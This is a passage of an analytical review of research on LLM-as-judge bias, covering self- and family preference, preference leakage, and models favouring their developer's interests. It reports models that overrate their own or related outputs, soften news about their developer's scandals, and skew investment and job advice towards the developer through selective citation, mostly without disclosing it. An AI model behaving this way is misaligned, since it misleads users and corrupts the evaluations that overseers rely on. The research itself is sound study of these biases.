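Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, did test closed models. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 596 prompts, and all nine then scored every answer on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. Three trained human raters scored the same answers. The analysis is a regression, which in simplified form is:

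judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + self bonus + family bonus + noise

The leniency term accounts for a judge that scores everyone highly, and β measures how closely the judge's scores follow the humans' scores. The self bonus applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family bonus only to answers from other models in its family. For example, if a judge has a leniency of 0.2, a β of 0.7 and a family bonus of 0.03 (invented numbers), and the humans scored two answers 0.9 each, the judge would give 0.2 + 0.63 = 0.83 to the answer from an unrelated model and 0.86 to the one from a model in its family.

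GPT and Claude judges gave a statistically significant bonus to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. When grading their own answers, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a positive bonus, two older Claude models gave almost none, and Llama 3 8B gave a negative one. The bonuses were small. A typical self bonus was about 0.02, and most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also about 0.02 apart, so a bonus of that size could change which of them came first.

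Unlike the column method, the regression relies on the human scores to capture each candidate's strength, because it has no separate term for it. Those scores are noisy. The raters' average agreement was only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. If GPT-4o's answers were better than the human scores indicate, the regression would count some of that quality as part of the GPT family bonus, much as Qwen's strength inflated its row score. It could also miss a real bonus for a family with weaker candidates, which may partly explain why Llama judges show no family preference here.

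Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the human scores can inflate their estimates. They still found the GPT and Claude family bonuses when they left out the weakest models' answers, adjusted for length, or replaced the human scores with scores from judges in another family. The finding is therefore fairly solid for those models, but all the judgments date from November 2024.

### Do rubrics remove family preference?

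A judge has less room for favouritism when it only has to decide whether an answer meets a specific criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether such yes-or-no rubrics remove the bias. They used twelve judges from five families, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on three benchmarks. IFEval has instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each judge had to say whether a piece of code would pass a given test. HealthBench has medical conversations with criteria written by people, some of them quite subjective. It has no answer key, so they used the majority vote of five LLM judges instead.

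Their measure looks only at criteria that an answer fails:

family ratio = how often the judge wrongly passes relatives / how often it wrongly passes unrelated models

A ratio of 1 means no family preference. On IFEval, all twelve judges had ratios above 1, but most were only slightly above it, and the 95% interval excluded 1 for just three. On LiveCodeBench, eleven of the twelve were clearly above 1, so even fully objective criteria don't remove the pattern.

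GPT-5's family ratio of 11.91 on LiveCodeBench is the most striking figure, but it is probably much too high. According to the paper, the family ratio excludes the judge's own answers, but 11.91 matches the paper's other figures only if those answers are included. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code failed. That was 5.5 times its rate for code from gpt-oss-120B, its only relative in the study, so the rate for gpt-oss-120B was about 7%. The rate for unrelated models averaged 1.9%. The family ratio should therefore be about 3.7 (7% divided by 1.9%). Averaging the 38% and the 7% instead gives about 22%, which is almost exactly 11.91 times the rate for unrelated models.

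The table gives corrected ratios for the three families with two models each. When the published ratio is the average of the judge's own ratio and its relative's, doubling the published ratio and subtracting the judge's own gives the relative's ratio.

| Judge | LiveCodeBench, published | LiveCodeBench, relative only | HealthBench, published | HealthBench, relative only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.91 | 3.7 | 1.37 | 1.20 |
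| gpt-oss-120B | 8.95 | 11.9 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.62 | 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.70 | 1.7 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.20 | 1.1 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.20 | 1.2 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Even the corrected ratios may overstate family preference, because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. GPT-5 wrongly passed about 6% of the failed tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an unrelated model that also programs well, compared with 7% for its relative. Most of GPT-5's ratio of 3.7 therefore seems to come from the graded model's ability. The same problem affects the ratio of 11.9 for gpt-oss-120B, which wrongly passed about 40% of GPT-5's failed tests but only 20% of its own. GPT-5 wrote the best code in the study, so its few mistakes were probably subtle.

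Weak candidates have the opposite effect and lower the ratio, because a judge can easily see that a poor answer fails a criterion. This affects Llama judges, since the Llama models had the lowest HealthBench scores. To check whether this explained the self-preference results, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's answers only with those of similarly good models. Claude Haiku 4.5's self ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13, but Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 0.71, so some judges may be stricter with answers like their own.

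The effect on final HealthBench scores was also uneven. These scores reflect criteria that a judge wrongly fails as well as those it wrongly passes, while the ratios count only the wrong passes. Relative to how it scored models in general, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100 but gave gpt-oss-120B 1.5 points too few. gpt-oss-120B gave GPT-5 about 2 points too few. The small Gemma 3 4B favoured its relatives much more, giving 8.5 extra points to the 12B model and 5.8 to the 27B model.

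Pombal and colleagues also compared rubrics with other grading formats on IFEval. Compared with rubrics, judges showed much more self-preference when choosing between two answers directly, and about the same amount when giving a single overall score. Rubrics therefore seem better than pairwise comparison, but some judges still favour related models when using them.

### A null result from a word game

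*SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) found no consistent favouritism among its judges. In its test, a model gets a secret word and writes a clue of at most five words. Someone who knows the word should recognise the clue, but an outsider should not be able to guess the word from it. A model from the Mixtral, Llama or Qwen line then plays both the person who knows the word and the outsider, and the score depends on the probability it assigns to the right choice. The scores these evaluators gave their own clues differed little from those they gave other models' clues, and the differences went in both directions.

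The published scores also allow a rough check for family preference, because the candidates include a newer or larger model from each evaluator's own family. After adjustment for each evaluator's strictness and each candidate's strength, evaluators gave these related models only 0.4 to 0.6 points out of 100 more than expected.

This result doesn't contradict the other studies, because the evaluators in SNEAK pick a word or a clue from a list instead of rating quality. A clue of a few words also has little style for a judge to favour. The result suggests that a developer can reduce the risk of bias by asking the judge to identify something instead of grading it.

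### When the candidate learned from the judge

Two models can be related even if they come from different developers. Developers often train a model (the student) on synthetic data, which is text written by another model, and the student picks up some of that model's habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named the resulting bias, in which a judge overrates a student because the judge or a related model generated the student's training data.

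They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained three copies of a small base model, Mistral 7B, each on one set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. The three generators then served as judges and compared the students in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. For each student in a pair, the measure takes two win rates, one from the student's own teacher and one from the other student's teacher:

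surplus = (win rate from own teacher − average of the two win rates) / average of the two win rates

The preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' surpluses. Like the column method, it holds the candidate fixed and changes the judge. If the table at the start of this section described two students and their teachers, the surpluses would be 5/65 = 8% and 5/35 = 14%, and the score would be 11%. For evenly matched students, the score equals the gap between the two judges in percentage points.

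With the Mistral students, the average score over the two benchmarks was 23.6% for the GPT-4o/Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama/Gemini and −0.1% for GPT-4o/Llama. The scores with the Qwen students were similar, at 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7% in the same order. Li and colleagues conclude that the bias exists in most pairs. But all the large scores involve Gemini, and the measure doesn't show which judge in a pair is biased. Perhaps only Gemini favoured its student, or perhaps GPT-4o and Llama have such similar preferences that each favoured the other's student about as much as its own.

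Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that generated the data, using only the Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini judges.

| Relationship between judge and data generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The generator was itself a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The generator was itself a student of the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
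| Same developer, same series | 8.9% |
| Same developer, older series | 2.8% |

The second and third rows show that the bias barely weakens over a generation. When a student of GPT-4o wrote the data for a new student, the judges still differed almost as much. The fourth row is closest to the case of a developer that generates training data with one of its models and grades the resulting model with another, because GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The score in the last row may be low partly because the judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were weaker, and a judge that guesses more often moves both win rates towards 50%.

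The training method also affects the score. It fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the generators only chose between pairs of answers for the student to learn from (direct preference optimization) instead of writing the answers themselves. It was −2.7% when the student was only given four example answers in its prompt. Mixing the synthetic data with text written by people lowered the score roughly in proportion to the amount of human text, and the bias did not disappear below any particular share of synthetic data.

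Evidence from outside these experiments is more limited. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, three Vicuna models that Li and colleagues count as GPT-4's students ranked an average of 1.33 places higher than on LMArena, a leaderboard based on human votes. Three models are too few to establish much, and the two leaderboards differ in other ways. A better test used pairs of answers that people had already compared, with one answer in each pair from a student of GPT-4. When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 still picked its student's fairly often. This error rate was 17.8 percentage points higher than the rate at which GPT-4 rejected its student's answer when people preferred it.

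To avoid this bias, an evaluator has to know where each candidate's training data came from, and most developers don't disclose it. The judges can't supply this information either. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers, they were right only 30% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. A small classifier trained for the task told the three students apart with 82% accuracy, so the answers do contain signs of which teacher each student learned from.

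## Why do judges favour text like their own?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for self-preference and family preference. A judge may recognise its own text, overrate any text that it finds predictable, react to labels that say who wrote an answer, or make the same mistakes as the candidate and so fail to catch them. All four could apply to the same judge, but they need different remedies. Hiding the labels, for example, helps only if the labels cause the bias.

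### Recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether a model prefers a text because the model wrote it. They say a model "recognises" its own text if it can pick it out more often than chance, whether or not the model has any notion of itself.

"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on news summaries. Each model summarised 1,000 articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. It then saw pairs of summaries, one its own and one from another model or a person, and was asked in separate prompts which it had written and which was better. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, while Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from other models'.

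In their main experiment, Panickssery and colleagues used fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, to teach GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. They trained the models on 500 articles and tested them on another 500. The training raised the models' accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. This also held when the training and test articles came from different datasets.

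Panickssery and colleagues give three reasons for reading this as cause and effect:

- Causation could run the other way if a model recognised its summaries by their higher quality. But judges did not prefer the summaries that the fine-tuned models wrote to those from the original models (the average preference was 0.46, where 0.5 is neutral).
- The training itself might have distorted the results. So they also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these models fell on the same line.
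- When they added labels that named the wrong author, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever XSUM summary carried their own label. There was no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" presents initial evidence that models favour their own text because they recognise it, but fine-tuning may well have changed more than recognition. It trained the models to answer "1" or "2" according to which summary was theirs, and the prompt about quality asks for the same answers in nearly the same wording. A model could have learned to point to its own summary whatever the question. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident. Before it, GPT-3.5 reversed 58% of its preferences when the summaries swapped places, and Llama 2 reversed 89%. A model that becomes more decisive gives more extreme answers to both questions, so its scores for recognition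 and self-preference could rise together without either causing the other. Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks doesn't rule this out, because practice at any comparison might make a model more decisive.

The check on reverse causation is also incomplete, because a model might answer "which did you write?" by choosing the summary it rates higher. The same doubt applies to Pombal and colleagues' finding that judges overrated their own answers more when they identified those answers as theirs.

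A cleaner test would change self-recognition inside a model without changing anything else. This may now be feasible. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports that Ackerman and Panickssery have controlled self-recognition by altering a model's internal activations.

Some judges favour their own answers without recognising them. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and give a reason for each answer. They then examined pairs in which the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right. In their main experiment, recognition and self-preference had a correlation of 0.63. But two judges they added later showed similar self-preference despite very different rates of recognition. GPT-OSS 20B identified its own answers 76% of the time and Mistral Small only 8%, yet they picked their own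 wrong answers in 72% and 73% of cases. Recognition can hardly explain Mistral's picks, though some of both judges' picks may reflect poor grading, the problem that Roytburg and colleagues designed their control for.

### Familiarity

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how predictable a whole text is to a particular model:

perplexity = exp(−average natural log of the probability of each token)

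If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their geometric mean is 0.25 and the text's perplexity is 1/0.25 = 4, the same as if the model had four equally likely options at each step. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model because it wrote the text by picking tokens it gave high probabilities.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges overrate low-perplexity text whoever wrote it, so that self-preference is a side effect. They used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. Their bias metric comes from research on fairness in classifiers:

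bias = how often the judge agrees when people preferred its own answer − how often it agrees when people preferred the rival's

GPT-4 as judge picked the answer people preferred in 1,852 of 1,960 comparisons (94.5%) when that answer was its own, but in only 118 of 278 (42.4%) when it was the rival's. The difference between these rates gives GPT-4 a bias of 0.52, the highest of the eight judges.

This metric can give a fair judge a high bias score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge always picks the better answer, its own answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and people choose wrongly 10% of the time. People then prefer the judge's answer in 81 + 1 = 82 pairs, and the judge agrees in 81 of these, or 99%. They prefer the rival's answer in 9 + 9 = 18 pairs, and the judge agrees in only 9, or 50%. The bias score is the difference, 0.49, even though the judge made no mistakes. An error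 rate of 10% is realistic, because two such people would agree 82% of the time, close to the 81% that Zheng and colleagues measured in 2023. Much of GPT-4's 0.52 could therefore come from errors in the human votes. For the same reason, a fair judge with weak answers would get a negative score, and three of the weaker models did.

The test of familiarity doesn't depend on this metric. For each pair of answers, Wataoka and colleagues calculated the difference in perplexity, then compared how often the judge and people chose each answer at a given difference. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Wataoka and colleagues also compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that didn't. The results were about the same for four of the six models, which suggests that those judges were responding to predictability rather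 than authorship. The test left out GPT-4, the judge with the highest bias score, because they had no perplexity figures for it. The models tested were also old and weak, although in later checks Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did.

*Who Judges Matters* extends the idea to model families. Tokens had an average log probability of −0.69 when an answer came from the judge's own family and −1.38 when it came from another, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. Adjusting for this difference produced the 61% reduction mentioned in the previous section, but the remaining family effect was still statistically significant. The paper does not claim that predictability causes 61% of the effect, because something else could make answers from the same family both more predictable and more highly rated. For instance, a judge that can solve a problem may find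 the correct solution more predictable and also be right to rate it higher.

Other results suggest that perplexity is only part of the explanation. Pombal and colleagues compared answers with similar perplexity. Among the most predictable quarter of answers, judges wrongly passed their own 1.48 times as often as those of other models on LiveCodeBench, but only 1.03 times as often on HealthBench. This is a coarse match, since a judge's own answers could still be the most predictable within that quarter. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested a judge on pairs of answers in different languages and found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between its preferences and the difference in perplexity. The judge also tended to prefer English answers to Chinese ones when the difference in perplexity was the same.

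Chae and colleagues argue that their story-element experiment counts against familiarity as well. Each model chose a characteristic set of elements, which should have been the most familiar to it, yet the models showed no self-preference on average. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the study did not measure perplexity. The elements were sentences that someone else had written, and a model that often chooses a sentence does not necessarily find its wording predictable.

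What is missing is an experiment that makes an answer more or less predictable to the judge while keeping its quality the same.

### Labels

A judge's scores can also change when the prompt says who wrote the answer. In the label experiment by Chae and colleagues, scores averaged over the ten judges were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label. Compared with no label, the "own" label raised scores by 0.15 points and the "other" label lowered them by 0.28, so about two thirds of the gap came from the lower scores under the "other" label.

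Six judges raised scores for one label and lowered them for the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave extra points to selections labelled as their own but did not clearly mark down the others. GPT-5.5 did the reverse. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but more for "another language model".

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals that Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten in a similar style. Relative to the "other" label, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24. It lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so the label doesn't simply make a judge more generous.

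Familiarity cannot explain these results, because the text stayed the same and only the label changed. Chae and colleagues suggest that recognition may work like a label, with the judge inferring the author from the text. They did not test this, and they leave open how a model represents the difference between "own" and "other".

Labels are unlikely to be the main cause of the bias in ordinary evaluations, because these usually hide which model wrote each answer. The judges that Ansari and colleagues tested favoured their own medical answers when names were hidden, and did so slightly less when names were shown. This suggests that labels at most add to an existing bias. They matter more when a developer's prompt tells a model that it is checking its own work, as can happen when a model revises its own drafts.

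### Shared mistakes

A judge without an answer key has to rely on the answer it would have given. If the model being graded makes a mistake the judge would also have made, the judge will probably mark the answer correct.

In this invented example, a judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and marks another model's answer correct whenever that answer matches its own. It grades two models, one related to it and one unrelated, which each answer 60 questions correctly.

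| | Related model | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and candidate both right | 50 | 50 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 15 | 5 |
| Marked correct | 65 | 55 |
| Actually correct | 60 | 60 |

The related model gains 10 points over an equally good rival, even though the judge has no preference for any style or author. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in real judges, which overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

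*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges give higher scores to models more similar to them. Its similarity measure, CAPA, uses kappa's formula but defines observed and chance agreement differently.

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. Correcting for chance agreement is necessary because two accurate models often agree simply by being right.

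For example, two independent models that are each right on 60% of four-option questions would both be right on 36% of them. Both would be wrong on 16%, and they would pick the same wrong option on a third of those, which adds about 5%. Chance agreement is therefore about 41%. If the models actually agree 70% of the time, their CAPA is (0.70 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or about 0.49. CAPA is higher when two models give the same wrong answer than when they give different ones, whereas a simple count of the questions both models fail treats the two cases alike.

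Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions from the MMLU-Pro test twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models it graded averaged 0.84. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had the higher multiple-choice accuracy (51% against 41%).

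Models similar to a judge might deserve higher scores, since a model that resembles a strong judge is probably strong too. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. Some of the remaining correlation may still reflect real quality, because the adjustment uses multiple-choice accuracy, whereas the judges marked free-text answers, and a model could be better at one than the other.

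Shared mistakes do not explain all self-preference either. When Roytburg and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-72B's wrong answers only with answers that contained the same mistake, the model still favoured its own.

### Hidden names, reworded answers and unrelated judges

The explanations make different predictions about what would reduce the bias.

| Explanation | Hide the names | Reword the answers | Use an unrelated judge |
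|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Bias remains if the style reveals the author | Bias falls if recognition falls | Bias disappears |
| Familiarity | Bias remains | Bias falls if both answers become equally predictable | Bias shifts to text that the new judge finds predictable |
| Labels | Bias disappears | No change while the labels stay | The "own" label no longer applies |
| Shared mistakes | Bias remains | Bias remains if the content stays the same | Bias falls only if the new judge makes different mistakes |

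The results with hidden names are evidence against labels as the explanation, but they fit the other three explanations. Rewording the text distinguishes better between those three, and Mahbub and Feng tried it in two ways.

Researchers first had another model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges then chose the rival's correct answer more often, by 3 to 7 percentage points for the four judges the researchers added later. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and changed answers. The changes also affected a judge's verdicts more when the reworded answer was its own than when it had written neither answer in the pair. Shared mistakes cannot explain this, since the answers still made the same claims.

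Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to reduced recognition, but familiarity would also explain it, because another model's synonyms make an answer less predictable to the judge. Familiarity would also explain why the effect is larger on a judge's own answers, since small changes tend to raise perplexity more sharply in text the model wrote, a pattern some detectors of AI text rely on. The size of the improvement also doesn't closely match the fall in recognition. Mistral Small improved the most, by 6.7 points, while its recognition fell by only 1.2 points. In a programming test with only around 22 cases, restyling Llama-3.3-70B's wrong code raised how often it chose GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct code from 23% to 55%, while recognition stayed at about 14%.

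Next, Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. If style or predictability were the whole explanation, the bias should have nearly vanished. Instead, judges picked their own wrong answers more often. They conclude that once the styles match, a judge chooses the answer it agrees with. This is the extreme case of shared mistakes, because a judge that grades its own wrong answer is likely to repeat the error. But this agreement doesn't explain why the bias grew instead of staying the same. Perhaps some judges weakened the correct argument when they paraphrased it.

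In another test, Mahbub and Feng set style against content by swapping the explanations, so that the judge's wrong option came with the rival's explanation and the rival's correct option came with the judge's explanation. The three larger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, so their own wording did influence them. The two smaller judges became less likely to choose it. At least in larger models, both style and content seem to contribute to the bias, and rewording can remove only the part that comes from style.

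Less direct evidence comes from judges grading text they did not write. In Li and colleagues' experiments on preference leakage, judges overrated models trained on the judges' text, even though they could not identify those models' answers. Recognition alone cannot explain this bias, but familiarity can do so more easily, since a model that imitates a judge's writing will produce text that is predictable to the judge.

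An unrelated judge may also share the candidate's mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that as models become more capable, their mistakes grow more alike, even across developers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, a different kind of automated grader, and found that the LLM judges also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. A developer can avoid any bias from recognition or "own" labels by switching to another company's judge, but the new judge may still miss many of the same errors.

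## Do models take their developer's side on matters of substance?

Unlike a preference for familiar text, developer-interest bias depends on what an answer is about. Suppose a Claude model grades two answers about whether a school should buy products from Anthropic, Claude's developer. One answer recommends buying them and the other advises against it. If the same person wrote both, neither has the advantage of a familiar style, so if the model overrates the recommendation, the likely reason is that the recommendation favours Anthropic.

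Most of the evidence on developer-interest bias comes from models that answer questions or recommend products, not from models that grade. Because a judge's own answer influences its verdict, a model that favors its developer when answering could plausibly do so when grading, but the evidence from answers doesn't establish this. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a different bias, a general enthusiasm for AI, which would benefit every AI company and not one in particular.

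### News stories about the developer

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models go easier on their own developer's scandals than on those of other companies. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from the *New York Times* and the link-sharing site Hacker News. Three models from each company discussed the stories in response to 25 prompts. Some prompts asked for a summary, some asked whether the author was biased, and others asked whether the user should boycott the company. LLM judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 on its language, content and completeness. The average of these three scores shows how favourable the answer was to the company in the story.

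One of the most favourable answers came from Claude Opus 4.7. Responding to a story about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, Claude advised the user to keep the subscription, reasoning that the delay was a matter of service, not trust. The advice is reasonable, and Claude might have given it about any company, so this answer alone can't show whether Claude was protecting Anthropic.

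The analysis therefore needs two comparisons. In an invented example, company A's models average 3.4 on stories about A and 3.0 on stories about other companies, while other companies' models average 2.7 and 2.9 on the same two sets. A's models are 0.4 points milder about A than about other companies. Other companies' models are 0.2 points harsher about A, perhaps because its scandals are worse. The tilt is the difference between these two gaps, 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6 points. Finke and Casper made this kind of comparison for every company with a regression that also allows for differences between judges and between prompts.

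The tilt can range from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that a company's models are as favourable as possible about their own company and as unfavourable as possible about all others. The last column converts the tilt to points on the judges' scale.

| Company | Tilt towards own company | 95% interval | Points on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | +0.59 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | +0.33 |
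| Anthropic | +0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | +0.19 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | +0.14 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | +0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.04 |

The tilt is statistically significant for the first four companies and absent, or too small to detect, for the other three. A preference for familiar text can't explain it, because every model read the same articles, which journalists or bloggers had written.

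A model might also doubt a story about events after its training data ends, which could look like loyalty to its developer. A keyword search found signs of such doubt in 22% of the Anthropic models' answers about Anthropic, compared with 9% of their answers about other companies. But adjusting for each model's cutoff date barely changed the results (Anthropic's tilt went from 0.047 to 0.045). And if a model is more likely to doubt bad news when it concerns its own developer, that is arguably part of the bias.

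The results for DeepSeek and Alibaba are less certain than their intervals suggest, because each is based on only a few stories and a different selection could change the estimates. The automated search found only 10 suitable stories about DeepSeek and 2 about Alibaba. Finke and Casper added 5 more about DeepSeek and 10 more about Alibaba by hand.

They also point out that the newest model from each of the four companies had the smallest tilt. The tilt dropped clearly between recent models from xAI (0.183 for Grok 4.20 to 0.130 for Grok 4.3) and DeepSeek (0.133 for V3.2 to 0.048 for V4 Pro). OpenAI's models show no such trend, with 0.032 for GPT-4o and 0.031 for GPT-5.5. Finke and Casper warn that newer models may simply be better at noticing that they are being tested.

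The experiment doesn't show where the tilt comes from. A company could train it in deliberately, or by accident, for instance by including employees' writing about the company in the training data. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop on its own the goal of protecting its developer. As possible evidence that the tilt is deliberate, they cite Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, which tell it to be cautious about harming Anthropic's reputation. This is weak evidence, because the passage is about harm from Claude's own actions, and the same guidelines say Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when it helps users.

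### Product recommendations and borrowed identities

A model's bias towards its developer has a more direct commercial effect when a user asks which AI model to choose. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank their own company's products and those of competitors for tasks such as coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning. On average, the models ranked their own company's products 0.2 places higher than the products' benchmark results justified, equivalent to one place in every five rankings. Models from all three companies showed the bias, OpenAI's most strongly.

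Benchmarks are an imperfect measure here because price, speed and reliability also matter to buyers. A model may also rank its developer's products higher because it has seen more text about them and can list more reasons in their favour. The user would get skewed advice whether the cause was uneven knowledge or a preference for the developer, but uneven knowledge would call for better information about rivals rather than a change in the model's preferences.

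Another set of 72 experiments, with about 41,000 queries to eight widely used models, tested whether the preference depends on the identity a model is given. In word-association tasks, the models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than those of competitors. When the researchers told models either their true identity or a false one, the preference followed the identity in the prompt, even if it was a rival's. According to the researchers, neither priming nor role-playing explains this, and the effect also appeared when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies.

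If that is right, the preference depends on which model the judge identifies as, not on which company trained it, much as authorship labels can change a judge's scores for the same text. A developer might then reduce the bias by leaving the judge's name and maker out of its prompt, but this may not be enough. The 25 prompts in *Corporate Loyalty* name the company in the story but don't tell the model who made it, and four companies' models still showed a tilt. Repeating the news-story experiment while telling each model that a different company made it would show whether that tilt also moves to the company named.

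### Investments and job offers

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for the same bias in questions where the company should make no difference to the answer. They define "value leakage" as cases where a model's preferences influence its answer against the user's wishes, and they infer those preferences mainly from the model's behaviour.

In the AI Bubble test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asks for the probability that the AI bubble will pop within five years. The researchers varied only the company's name, using six different companies. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which made the investment look safer. GPT models showed no preference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google.

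A second test, AGI Tweet, uses a post in which a critic argues that LLMs will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and tags one company at the end. The user asks how likely it is that any company will reach AGI with LLMs. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave more optimistic answers when the post tagged Anthropic, and Gemini again leaned slightly the other way.

No single answer can show this bias, because estimates vary anyway. Betley and colleagues therefore estimated what share of a model's answers must have been biased to produce the overall difference:

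biased share = (favourable share for own company − favourable share for others) / (1 − favourable share for others)

In AI Bubble, an answer counts as favourable if it is below the median estimate for other companies, so the favourable share for those companies is 50%. In a hypothetical case where 65% of a model's estimates were below that median when the user mentioned its own developer, the share of biased answers would be (0.65 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 30%. The formula assumes that biased answers are always favourable and that the rest are favourable as often as answers about other companies.

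The bias took a subtler form in the Job Offer test. The user has an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but duller offer from another. They ask only for research papers on how much interesting work matters, with short summaries. A judge scored each summary from 0 (supports staying) to 100 (supports leaving). All the Claude models described the research as more supportive of leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when Anthropic was the current employer. The GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

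One example is a paper on how employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which is a reason not to worry about a dull offer. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The model's summaries of the paper also leaned more towards leaving when the offer came from Anthropic, with an average score of 60 against 53. The bias lies mostly in which research the model mentions, so each answer could be accurate and still mislead.

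The models seldom disclosed their bias. Most mentioned a possible bias in under 1% of their Job Offer answers. The exception was Claude Fable 5, which mentioned a conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic. In AI Bubble, Claude models often noted a conflict of interest in their reasoning but rarely acknowledged that it had changed their estimate, so a developer can't rely on a model's explanation to reveal the bias.

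These tests do not rank companies fairly, because Betley and colleagues developed most of them on Claude models first and so were more likely to end up with tasks on which Claude is biased.

### The same gap in a competitor's model

In an online discussion of *Value Leakage*, a reader who had reanalysed the AI Bubble data for Claude Opus 4.8 objected that much of the gap may not come from loyalty. Claude's estimates were about as low for Google as for Anthropic. More importantly, Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave its lowest estimates for Anthropic. When the reader measured each model's shift from its own estimate with no company mentioned, Gemini's estimates for Anthropic showed most of the shift that Claude's did.

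In an invented example, Claude's estimate drops from 40% when no company is named to 33% when Anthropic is, while Gemini's drops from 40% to 35%. Claude's shift is 7 points, but only 2 are specific to Claude. The other 5 might come from something both models associate with Anthropic, such as a safer business.

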